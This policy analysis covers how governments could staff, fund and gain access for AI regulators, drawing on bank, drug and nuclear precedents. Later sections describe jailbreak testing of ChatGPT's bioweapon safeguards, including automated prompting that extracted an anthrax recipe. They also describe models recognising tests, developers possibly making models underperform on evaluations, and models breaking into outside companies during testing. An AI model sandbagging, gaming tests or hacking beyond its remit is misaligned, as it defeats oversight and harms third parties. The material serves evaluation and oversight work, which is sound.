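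Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the law. The AI Office will have to work out separately whether Meta complies, which takes more of its small staff's time than checking a signatory against the code. The code's content also depends on what the companies will accept, since a demanding code is useless if nobody signs it.

#### Emergency powers

A government can also act first and justify itself later. OSHA can issue an emergency standard that takes effect immediately if workers are in "grave danger", but it has to replace the standard with a permanent one within six months. OSHA issued nine such standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or struck down five of them, at least in part. One of the five lowered the limit on asbestos exposure. OSHA expected it to prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found that estimate too uncertain. OSHA issued no more emergency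 standards until the Covid-19 pandemic, when the Supreme Court blocked its rule that large employers require vaccination or testing.

The agency that regulates mines has done much better with nearly the same power. It issued five emergency standards between 1987 and 2012, and nobody challenged any of them in court. It regulates a single industry and inspects every mine at least twice a year, so its staff already know the dangers. Emergency powers seem to work best for regulators who already understand the hazard.

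The American government handled its AI emergency in June 2026 differently. The Department of Commerce used export controls, which were written for other purposes, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It lifted the controls within weeks, after informal negotiations. The government's testing centre had apparently examined one of the models a few days before, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent and less stable than a statute. The approach was fast, but neither companies nor regulators can plan around it.

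#### Duties that start at a threshold

Legislators who disagree about whether AI is already dangerous may still agree on what to do if it becomes dangerous. They can pass a duty now that applies only once a model crosses a measured threshold, so that the slow work of legislating is finished before the duty is needed. The AI Act has a version of this. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and its developer then has extra safety duties. The Commission can change this number without a new law.

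Computing power is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could use an eighth of the computing to match a model that had only just crossed the threshold. The extra duties would not apply to the new model unless the Commission noticed it and designated it individually.

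A threshold based on capability itself would avoid this problem but would be much harder to measure. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a plausible range that began at 5.3 hours. If a law had set the threshold at 10 hours, Anthropic could reasonably have said that its model fell below it. Developers would also have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests. For such a law to work, a government needs testers whose results hold up when developers dispute them, and needs them before the first model comes close to the threshold.

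#### Capacity before restrictions

Some legislators want to build up expertise before deciding on restrictions. The bill on the testing centre takes this approach by authorising money and calling for a study of whether the centre should have more powers and whether it should leave its parent agency, NIST. Lawmakers who disagree about regulation can support such a bill, which may be why it passed the committee unanimously while the Great American AI Act stalled. The mine regulator's record also suggests that knowledge gathered early makes later rules faster and easier to defend. Compulsory reporting can provide such knowledge, and the state laws in California and New York already require some.

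The danger is that the restrictions never come. A government can point to its testing centre whenever anyone asks what it is doing about AI. The United States has had such a centre since 2024, but nobody is obliged to act on its findings, as the events of June showed. Experts may also soon leave a body if others ignore its advice.

Legislators could reduce this danger by combining the last two approaches. A statute could fund the testers immediately, require developers to give them information, and specify which duties begin if the testers find a particular dangerous ability. The AI Act does part of this. Its panel of 60 independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office about a model, which allows the office to evaluate it. The office still has to decide what to do next, but it doesn't need further permission from the legislature.

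## Finding, paying and keeping expert staff

If independent scientists warn the EU AI Office about a dangerous model, the office's staff have to judge whether the scientists are right and then defend that judgement against the company's engineers. People who can do this are scarce, and frontier developers pay them far more than governments do. But governments have hired many specialists quickly before, including American bank examiners in 1933, European bank supervisors in 2013 and 2014, and American drug reviewers after 1992. Each agency did the job it had hired people for, but also caused problems by hurrying.

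### Examining nearly 8,000 banks in three months

About 4,000 American banks suspended business in 1933. In June Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to repay depositors when a bank failed, and required the insurance to start on 1 January 1934. Banks in the Federal Reserve System joined automatically. Other banks had to apply, and the FDIC had to examine each one before insuring it. Its directors first met on 11 September, which left them 16 weeks to get the examinations done.

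They created an examining division on 1 October. According to the FDIC's *Annual Report of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (1935), the federal supervisor of national banks and the state banking departments lent or transferred every examiner they could spare. The FDIC added experienced bankers and former examiners, and put its 47 field offices mostly in buildings that state officials or another federal agency already used. The FDIC's *Report of Operations* (1934) tracks how quickly the work went, with running totals for everything except staff:

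| Date in 1933 | Examiners and assistants | Banks examined | Applications approved | Applications rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October | 999 | 1,644 | 431 | 55 |
| 30 November | 1,601 | 4,734 | 2,445 | 356 |
| 9 December | 1,676 | 6,555 | 3,734 | 504 |
| 20 December | 1,145 | 7,474 | 5,684 | 849 |
| 30 December | 338 | 7,785 | 6,496 | 977 |

The examiners completed examinations of 1,821 banks in the nine days to 9 December, or about one bank per examiner every eight days. By the end of the year, only 49 of the 7,834 applicants were still waiting for an examination.

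The legal test made this pace possible. A bank qualified if its assets were worth at least what it owed depositors and other creditors. Someone who had spent years valuing loans for a state banking department could apply that test anywhere in the country with little new training. The FDIC also told banks in early October which credit records to prepare.

Some of the work was uneven because the examiners' experience varied widely. In September 1934 the Treasury had to convene the heads of all the federal examining forces to agree on what counted as a slow, doubtful or lost loan. The standard for approval was also low. Only 48 percent of the banks that the FDIC approved still had all their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer, and 10 percent had none left. In a later history, the FDIC explains that Congress had wanted it to accept every solvent bank, and concedes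 that the thinly capitalised ones were a huge risk to the insurance fund.

The FDIC therefore spent 1934 examining the banks again, starting with the weakest. Among banks it examined more than once, the number without sound capital fell from 744 to 45. About 1,000 applicants had been insolvent at first, but most raised local money or got government investment, and only about 140 were never admitted.

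Only nine insured banks failed in 1934, but this is weak evidence that the examiners had done well. The FDIC itself attributed the low number to government aid, the economic recovery and the failures of 1933, which had already removed many of the worst banks.

### Borrowing Europe's bank supervisors

After the financial crisis, euro-area governments decided to move supervision of their largest banks from national authorities to the European Central Bank (ECB). The law passed in October 2013, and the ECB took over in November 2014. The European Court of Auditors' *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016) describes the hiring as a considerable success given the short time available. The ECB advertised 113 times and attracted 25,000 applicants. It filled about 85 percent of its 1,073 approved posts by the end of 2014 and 96 percent a year later. The auditors checked a sample of the new staff's CVs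 against the job requirements and found those staff qualified, although the ECB didn't check references systematically until December 2015.

The ECB could manage with about 1,000 people because the national authorities still did most of the work. Each of the 129 largest banking groups has its own joint supervisory team, which an ECB official leads but whose members mostly work for national authorities. In March 2016 the national authorities supplied 846 full-time posts to these teams and the ECB 455.

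Borrowing staff this way was quick, but it gave the ECB little control. The ECB had aimed to provide a quarter of the teams' staff itself, which would have required about 1,200 people from the national authorities. They reported 1,005 in October 2013, but that included inspectors and others who did different work. By January 2015 the number was 801. When the ECB complained, some members of its supervisory board answered that they had only reported how many people they had, not promised any. In September 2015 the board's chair asked 12 authorities for more staff, and only six agreed to the full request.

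The ECB also couldn't choose the staff it borrowed from national authorities. All 12 authorities that answered the auditors' questionnaire said the ECB had never rejected one of their candidates. The ECB had no procedure for assessing candidates, and when it asked about their qualifications, the authorities cited data protection rules. A national supervisor on a joint team took instructions from the ECB's coordinator, but his promotion depended on his managers at the national authority.

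Nobody had estimated the workload beforehand. The ECB based its staffing on the national authorities' earlier staff numbers, although it planned to supervise banks more intrusively. Four months after the takeover, the two departments in charge of the joint teams asked for 117 more permanent posts. Most coordinators for the smaller banks led two to four teams at once. The chair estimated that the ECB and its partners had about 60 percent as many staff per bank as American supervisors had.

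The European Court of Auditors is a reliable source on the hiring, but it could establish little about how well the new staff supervised banks because the ECB withheld its inspection reports and most of the other documents the auditors needed. A later audit suggests that the staff shortage lasted. According to Investment Officer, a financial news site, the auditors criticised understaffing at both the ECB and the national authorities, and found that the ECB didn't systematically use its powers against banks that measured their bad loans poorly.

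### Paying for faster drug reviews

The FDA already had experienced reviewers in 1992, but too few of them. Reviews of new drugs took about 30 months on average, including the time companies spent answering questions, according to an article in the magazine Regulation (2002). The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. The fees had to come on top of its normal budget, and it could spend them only on drug review. In exchange, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would act on 90 percent of ordinary applications within a year and 90 percent of urgent ones within six months.

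The FDA's first user fees paid for nearly 600 more reviewers. The agency's white paper *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* reports that the staff working on new drugs grew from 1,277 in 1992 to 2,503 in 2004, by which time fees covered about half the cost of reviews. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) found that approval times had fallen both for ordinary drugs and for those promising a large improvement in treatment.

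The same auditors also found that the fees had increased reviewers' workload, more reviewers were leaving, and those who stayed got less training. The FDA's other activities received a smaller share of its money. Reviewers were under pressure to meet targets, and training was one of the few things they could postpone without missing a target.

It was disputed whether the faster reviews also made drugs less safe. GAO found that the share of newly approved drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had risen recently, though the size of the rise depended on the years compared. According to BioCentury's *GAO reports on PDUFA* (2002), the FDA replied that the rise appeared only in one four-year period and that the rate had been falling from the 2 percent recorded just before the fees began.

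Withdrawals are rare, so both could be right. If the FDA approves 120 new drugs in four years, a 2 percent withdrawal rate means two or three drugs, and two more withdrawals would nearly double the rate.

*GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate* (Lurie, 2002) cites a 1998 survey by Lurie's campaign group, Public Citizen, in which FDA reviewers said they had opposed 27 drugs that the agency approved in the previous three years. The reviewers may have been wrong about the drugs, and the group had criticised the user-fee law for years, but the survey suggests that managers sometimes overruled the experts the fees had paid for. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had serious safety problems more often than drugs approved at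 other times. FDA staff disputed their data.

The argument was hard to settle partly because Congress had required the FDA to report on speed. GAO's *FDA User Fees* (1994) had warned that the required measures weren't enough to judge the effect on public health. When Congress renewed the fees in 2002, ten years after the first fees, it included money to double the number of staff who monitor drugs after approval, to 200, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approving, Recalling Drugs at a Faster Pace*.

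### Which of these conditions hold for AI

| | FDIC, 1933 | ECB, 2013–14 | FDA, from 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert staff at the start | None of its own | None of its own for this work | 1,277 |
| Time taken | Ten weeks to the peak | A little over a year | 12 years to nearly double |
| Staff reached | 1,676 examiners and assistants | About 910, plus about 800 borrowed | 2,503 |
| Output | 7,785 banks examined | Supervision of the largest banks began on schedule | Faster approvals |
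| Main defects | Let in many banks with little capital | Too few staff and little control over borrowed ones | Less training, more departures, disputed safety record |

In all three cases, someone else had already trained the experts, the agency had set aside money for them, and they had a task whose completion was easy to check and a deadline set by law or by a target.

AI also has experts trained elsewhere, but many of the best work for the companies that governments want to oversee. An examiner whom Ohio lent to the FDIC in 1933 kept doing much the same job, but an engineer who leaves OpenAI for a regulator may give up a fortune to examine former colleagues' work. Governments can also borrow staff from universities, cybersecurity agencies and allies' AI institutes, but none of these has hundreds of people to spare.

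AI supervisors have few tasks as clear as testing whether a bank is solvent, though some parts of model evaluation come close. UK AISI, for example, measures whether a model can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. A new recruit with the right background could probably run that test within weeks. But supervisors have no agreed test for whether a developer has done enough to keep its model safe, so adding staff to that work would mostly add differing opinions.

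The drug fees are a warning against choosing a task because it is easy to check. The AI Office could probably meet a target of answering every safety document within 60 days, but its staff would then have a reason to approve doubtful documents as the deadline approached.

Dedicated funding is the easiest of these conditions for a government to create. The FDIC got $150 million from the Treasury in its first three months and had spent less than $3 million on operations by the following June, so a lack of money can't have held back its hiring. The ECB charges fees to the banks it supervises, and the FDA charges fees to drug companies. The AI bodies depend on government budgets, though some people have proposed that the industry pay.

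The EU has had a fixed date for AI since the Act came into force in August 2024, which gave the AI Office two years to hire before its powers over general-purpose models began. It still had far fewer staff by then than the bank supervisors had. The date may have mattered less because missing it would have hurt nobody immediately. When the AI Office is short of staff, a few dozen companies receive fewer questions. If the FDIC had been late in 1933, thousands of banks would have opened in January 1934 without insurance while their competitors had it, and their depositors would have noticed.

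### Does higher pay attract better people?

Field experiments show fairly clearly that higher pay helps governments recruit able staff for ordinary public jobs. In Mexico, Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi (2013) studied a government programme hiring development workers for poor regions. It offered 5,000 pesos a month in some places and 3,750 in others, chosen at random. The higher offer attracted applicants who did better on ability tests, had earned more in their previous jobs and were no less interested in public service. They were also more likely to accept the job.

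How a government describes a job also affects whom it recruits and how much work they do. Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues (2020) worked with the Zambian government when it recruited community health workers. Posters in some districts stressed the chance to build a career, and in others the chance to help the community. The job and the pay were the same. The recruits who answered the career posters were better qualified and visited 29 percent more households.

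These results are evidence against the common worry that better pay or prospects attract people who care less about the work. They are weaker evidence about AI experts, because a raise of a third, as in Mexico, makes a difference when other offers are of a similar size but almost no difference to someone whose other offer is worth millions. Fair selection matters too, as it did for the postal services in the letter experiment.

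UK AISI has gone further than most public bodies in loosening the rules. Britain's civil service normally pays staff by grade and must hire them on merit through open competition. The independent commission that enforces the hiring rule allows exceptions for temporary staff and secondees, usually for up to two years. The institute's technical jobs also fall outside the government's usual pay scale for digital specialists. Its job advertisements have split the top package of £145,000 into a base salary of about £69,000 and a "technical talent allowance" of about £76,000. The allowance more than doubles the post's pay without requiring changes to pay in the rest of the civil service.

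A salary of £145,000 (about $195,000) is still low by the standards of frontier developers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty" in government. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute, sold his early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 observers thought it could soon be worth $900 billion.

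These stories come from people who took the job, and nobody has counted those who refused. Recruiting remains difficult, according to The New York Times. But the AI Security Institute can offer staff things that other employers can't. It advertises access to unreleased models from several competing companies, whereas someone at OpenAI can't normally study Anthropic's unreleased models. It also advertises priority use of a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion.

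The institute could afford higher pay. Paying 100 technical staff the full £145,000 would cost £14.5 million, about 22 percent of its £66 million annual budget. Pay rules and political embarrassment are probably tighter limits than the budget, since a minister would have to defend paying a young engineer far more than the prime minister.

### Counting the AI bodies

Published figures for the three main AI bodies seem to contradict each other, but most of the differences come from counting different things.

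| Body | Staff in 2026 | Money per year |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | £66 million (about $88 million) |
| EU AI Office | More than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit | Part of the European Commission's spending |
| CAISSI | Probably a few dozen | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that UK AISI had roughly 100 employees. The institute counts more than 100 technical staff and lists other teams separately, so the newspaper's number is probably a rounded count of the technical staff.

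The British institute's annual budget is roughly six to eight times that of its American counterpart, CAISSI, depending on whether a temporary loan is counted. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, put CAISSI's yearly allocation at about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer had reported in July that the British body had almost six times the funding, because it included half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. The loan raises CAISSI's money to about $15 million this year, but that increase will disappear when the loan runs out. The New York Times' comparison makes the British body look nearly 50 times richer because it sets £360 million, which must be a total for several years, beside the roughly $10 million CAISSI would get in 2026. At its current rate, the British institute would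 take about five and a half years to spend £360 million.

CAISSI's size has to be inferred from Transformer's report that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. CAISSI's $10 million allocation would pay for about 50 people at the British institute's top rate and leave nothing for computing. It does have very good people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. But when OpenAI and Anthropic published safety documents for their new models in 2026, they credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISSI with none.

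The House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million a year, less than a quarter of its British counterpart's budget. Obernolte cited uncertainty about the centre's needs when he withdrew his $100 million amendment, but Transformer's sources said House rules barred the bill from authorising more than $20 million, the ceiling set by the committee that controls spending. Both accounts may be true.

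For the EU, the number of staff who examine advanced models is much more useful than the total of 140. Pisonero Hernández reported in June, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, had said in a reply that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan's count of 36 in August was for the unit that evaluates models, so the two figures may cover different staff, or a few people may have left.

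Neither figure is close to what outside experts think the office needs. Christoph cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a think tank, that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The comparable number today is about 40. The office has over 140 staff in total, but they include people who work on policy, research funding and helping businesses use AI.

Growing from 40 to 160 staff in four years means adding 30 people a year, fewer than the ECB's hundreds. If a fifth of the staff left each year, the office would have to replace about 68 people over that period, bringing total hires to about 188. Its duties are also growing. The AI Omnibus made it the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms.

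The ECB's joint teams, a useful benchmark, averaged about 44 people for the largest and most complex banks and about five for the smallest. In an internal review, the ECB described the smallest teams as "very constrained". The AI Office sent its first questions to more than 30 developers. If the 40 people in its safety unit concentrated on the ten most important of them, each developer would get four people, fewer than the ECB's average for its smallest banks.

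The office hopes to fill part of the gap with borrowed experts. Besides its scientific panel of 60, it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying AI systems, as lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission. The EU's cybersecurity agency also helps. The ECB started with borrowed experts too, and the lesson from its experience is to settle the terms early. Before the office needs its panel members in a dispute, it should know how many days each will work and whether they may examine companies that fund their research.

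### Empty posts and short stays

Money and approved posts don't always bring people in. In 2022 the Pentagon gave one of its offices the job of overseeing the military's responsible use of AI. By February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to a GAO review reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The ECB had 25,000 applicants for about 1,000 jobs, and a date on which it would become the supervisor of Europe's largest banks. A post in a small oversight office inside a department that is racing to use AI is probably less attractive to applicants.

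Other American agencies had AI experts and lost them. According to Government Executive (2026), the US tax agency's AI team had lost half its staff by May 2025, before the agency closed the office, and three-quarters of its AI governance team left. The agency also dismissed generative AI experts who were still on probation, since new employees have weaker legal protection. Some later came back, but many of them went to unrelated jobs to fill gaps left by other departures.

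Probation matters more for a new AI regulator than for an old agency. Firing everyone hired in the past year would leave a tax office with most of its experience, but could leave a newly created regulator with almost no staff.

Federal data leaders also report losing staff. In a survey of 189 chief data officers and other data leaders, about 40 percent said they had lost six or more employees in 2025. The share of chief data officers with more than ten staff fell from 28 to 14 percent in a year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agency data leads worry about staff capacity to tackle statutory requirements* (2026). These offices don't regulate AI, but they would be among the first places a new AI regulator looked to borrow staff. People have also left CAISI, including two directors in 2026.

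Experts on a tour of duty leave even without political trouble. If they stay two years on average, an institute with 100 of them has to hire 50 every year to stay the same size, and existing staff have to spend time interviewing and training the new hires. The FDA's reviewers had less time for training when the agency was taking in the most newcomers.

Some staff turnover is useful because knowledge of AI ages quickly. A recent arrival from a frontier developer has seen how it trains its models in 2026, which an engineer who left in 2024 has not. But cases against companies last longer than two years. Upjohn kept the FDA in dispute over Panalba for years, and a company facing a fine of 3 percent of its revenue can wait until the engineer who understood the case goes back to industry.

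An AI regulator could handle this by hiring two kinds of staff on different terms. Testers with current knowledge could come for two years on high allowances. Lawyers, investigators and a smaller group of engineers could have permanent jobs and keep the records and methods that a court will ask about. The FDIC did something like this in 1933. It let four-fifths of its examiners go within three weeks of peak staffing, and by the end of 1934 it had a permanent force of 438 examiners and assistants who knew which banks needed attention.

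## Getting access to AI companies and testing their models

However good its staff are, a regulator can test only the models that developers let it see. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly about to withhold their new models from UK AISI, and Anthropic had already declined once that month to submit a model for testing (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release. It dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute's staff and budget stayed the same throughout, but a foreign government could decide whether it had new models to test.

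### What each kind of access shows

A regulator can get five main kinds of access to a developer:

| Access | What a regulator can learn | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the developer tested and what it found | Poor tests and anything the developer left out |
| The released model | How the product treats ordinary users | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| The model before release | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, while the developer can still fix them | How millions of people will use it |
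| Training data and internal records | How the developer built the model, and which warnings its staff raised | Anything nobody wrote down |
| People on site | How staff work from day to day, and accidents soon after they happen | Work that the company hides or does elsewhere |

Access to a model also varies in depth. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts it into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings or the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). White-box access gives evaluators full access to the model's internal calculations.

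If evaluators ask a released model 100 questions about making a virus more dangerous and it refuses 95 of them, they learn that its safeguards usually work, but not how much it knows about viruses. Someone who stole the model could fine-tune it until it stopped refusing. Evaluators can measure that danger only if the developer lets them fine-tune the model too, or gives them a version without safeguards. Seeing the model's chain of thought also helps, because it may show that the model knew an answer and held it back. The public version may limit how many questions evaluators can ask, which makes their results less reliable.

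Testing finished models, however thoroughly, would not have revealed the most alarming events of 2026. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into outside organisations did so during the developers' own tests. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had broken into the systems of three real companies in the same way, partly by guessing login details (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). To learn of such events promptly, a regulator needs compulsory reports, internal records or people on site.

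### How nuclear and bank regulators got inside

American nuclear inspectors used to travel to power plants from five regional offices. GAO's *Is It Working* (1979) found that they spent about a quarter of their time at the plants and the rest preparing for and evaluating inspections. In June 1974 the government began a two-year trial in which two inspectors lived near the reactors and together covered four sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over nuclear safety in 1975, approved the idea in 1977. It had 20 resident inspectors in 1978, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

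The NRC adopted resident inspectors to improve its inspections, not in response to a disaster. The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979, when a reactor partly melted down, at first slowed the programme but then made it grow much faster. At the end of September 1979 the NRC had only 40 resident inspectors instead of the 49 it had planned, partly because it had sent staff to deal with the accident, according to an NRC report. It then planned to have 157 a year later. By December 1980 it had filled 94 percent of its target, about as many posts as it thought it could keep filled. In 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector.

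Full coverage came seven years after the first trial, and the trial and the decision took about three of those years. Without that early work, the NRC would have had to design the programme in the middle of a crisis.

Today each U.S. nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors. The owner must give them an office and let them go wherever its own employees can. They read control-room logs, attend planning meetings, watch repairs and can visit at night. The NRC normally moves them to another site after a few years so they don't become too close to the staff they inspect. They also take refresher training on their type of reactor every three years (NRC), but an inspector at an AI developer would need it every few months.

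American bank supervisors took longer to station staff inside the companies they oversee. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, relied on periodic examinations from the 1860s. It began keeping examiners at the largest banks year-round only in the late twentieth century, as those banks became too big and complex for occasional visits.

Examiners can be on site and still miss what matters. In 2012 the agency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion on complicated bets. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left those trades out of some of its routine reports, and that the examiners had not followed up repeated breaches of its risk limits.

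AI regulators could start a small version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) resident inspector program. Two inspectors at each of the ten most important developers would make 20, as many resident inspectors as the NRC had in 1978 and about half the staff of the EU AI Office's safety unit. The inspectors would need a legal right to work on site. The powers that Christoph lists for the AI Office cover documents, source code and access to models, but not stationing staff inside a company. The office may be looking for something closer to the nuclear arrangement, since it has invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of the models with the greatest risks.

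### Access to AI developers in 2026

Britain and the United States rely mainly on agreements for access. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy explain in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen and Tabassi used to advise the American government on AI.

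Voluntary access can still be fast and valuable. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for a public release. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States that got to test the model, and published its findings six days after the announcement. But The New York Times reports that developers don't tell the institute how they trained their models.

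The American centre, CAISSI (still called CAISI in mid-2026), has similar agreements, but the US government has made them less visible to the public. In May 2026 the Department of Commerce removed a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models (Transformer).

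An executive order of 2 June then created a second route to testing, run by national security agencies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, sets a classified threshold for hacking ability and decides which models cross it. The government may then ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before they go to selected "trusted partners". In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes, because the same official sets and applies the standard. She proposes adding assessors from government-funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money.

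The White House finalised the details of its voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities in August, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It did not publish them (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train models to pass them and attackers might learn from them. Those risks are a weaker reason to hide who makes the decisions and how developers can appeal.

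The EU can compel access. Its first formal letters, sent in August, were headed "Simple request for information", and developers whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions (Mätzler). Refusing access to a model can itself lead to a fine (WSGR). The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could be an easy way to learn what a company leaves out of its documents.

The office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office's legal power made a difference here, because a British official with the same doubts, working under a voluntary arrangement, could only have asked again. But reports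 of the EU's enforcement so far describe only requests for information. The office has yet to show publicly that it can examine a model against a developer's wishes.

If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can settle the matter by making commitments the developer offers legally binding.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a new, mostly industry-funded standards body for the United States in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would voluntarily submit their most capable models to it up to 30 days before release. Once its tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body would update its tests about every three months. It would design them with developers at first, and later write its own and keep them secret.

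The 30 days Hassabis proposes for testing are probably enough to run tests that already exist, since UK AISI reported on Mythos within a week of its announcement. But 30 days is a short time to investigate an unexpected result. When Frances Kelsey reviewed thalidomide at the FDA, she could restart the review clock whenever she needed more evidence. Hassabis doesn't say what would happen if testers still had doubts on day 30. His proposal also centres on release, so it would do little about accidents that happen while a developer is still testing a model.

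### One safeguard test, from question to repair

In 2025, deep access let UK AISI test whether OpenAI's safeguards could stop a determined user from getting ChatGPT to help with a biological weapon. OpenAI let the institute see prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model that didn't refuse requests, the company's internal rules on what to block, and the chain of thought of the AI monitors that watch conversations.

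The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get a model to give a wide range of forbidden answers. In 2026, The New York Times watched four experts do the same kind of work. They asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of prompts, until it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

In the 2025 tests, the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some of them in its software. In response to others, it retrained its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests, or changed how it enforced its rules.

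OpenAI itself published this account and chose which findings to act on. Still, the testers would have struggled to find so many flaws through the public version of ChatGPT, where they could not have seen why a monitor let something through.

UK AISI has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, so a regulator would learn very little from a simple pass or fail. It would learn more from how long experts need to break the safeguards. The institute reported in 2025 that its experts broke one model's biological safeguards in about ten minutes, but needed more than seven hours for a model released six months later. In 2026 they took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Because that test covered hacking rather than biology, the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards have got worse. A regulator could set a minimum time, provided that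 equally skilled people did every test.

### Why test results are hard to trust

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". One problem is that benchmarks saturate, as METR's did in early 2026, and then no longer show which of the best models is more dangerous. Updating benchmarks quarterly, as Hassabis proposes, would help, but someone has to write the harder tasks and pay skilled people to try them.

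Test results also often come without any estimate of their uncertainty. Suppose evaluators try a dangerous task *n* times and the model always fails. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest success rate that the result can't reasonably rule out:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that bound to 1 percent takes about 300 attempts without a success. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries would fail all 20 attempts 82 percent of the time, but an attacker who ran 1,000 automated attempts would almost certainly succeed. An accurate report that a model "failed all 20 attempts" can therefore make the model seem safer than it is.

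The formula assumes that the evaluators are as good at getting results out of the model as an attacker would be. Whether they are is often the larger uncertainty, and more attempts don't reduce it.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed AI models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. UK AISI studies whether models change their behaviour when they notice a test. Evaluators can make tests more realistic. They can also look in the chain of thought for signs that the model suspects a test, which is another reason to ask for access to more than its answers.

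Finally, a test covers one version of a system, and developers keep adding tools, retraining classifiers and adjusting what the model will refuse. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a test of one can't show whether the other is safe. Regulators could require developers to report important changes and repeat the affected tests, but they would first have to decide which changes are important.

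### How much testing counted with Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations for defensive work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government about the release several times beforehand and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The American testing centre, then called CAISI, seems to have tested the model in the days before the shutdown.

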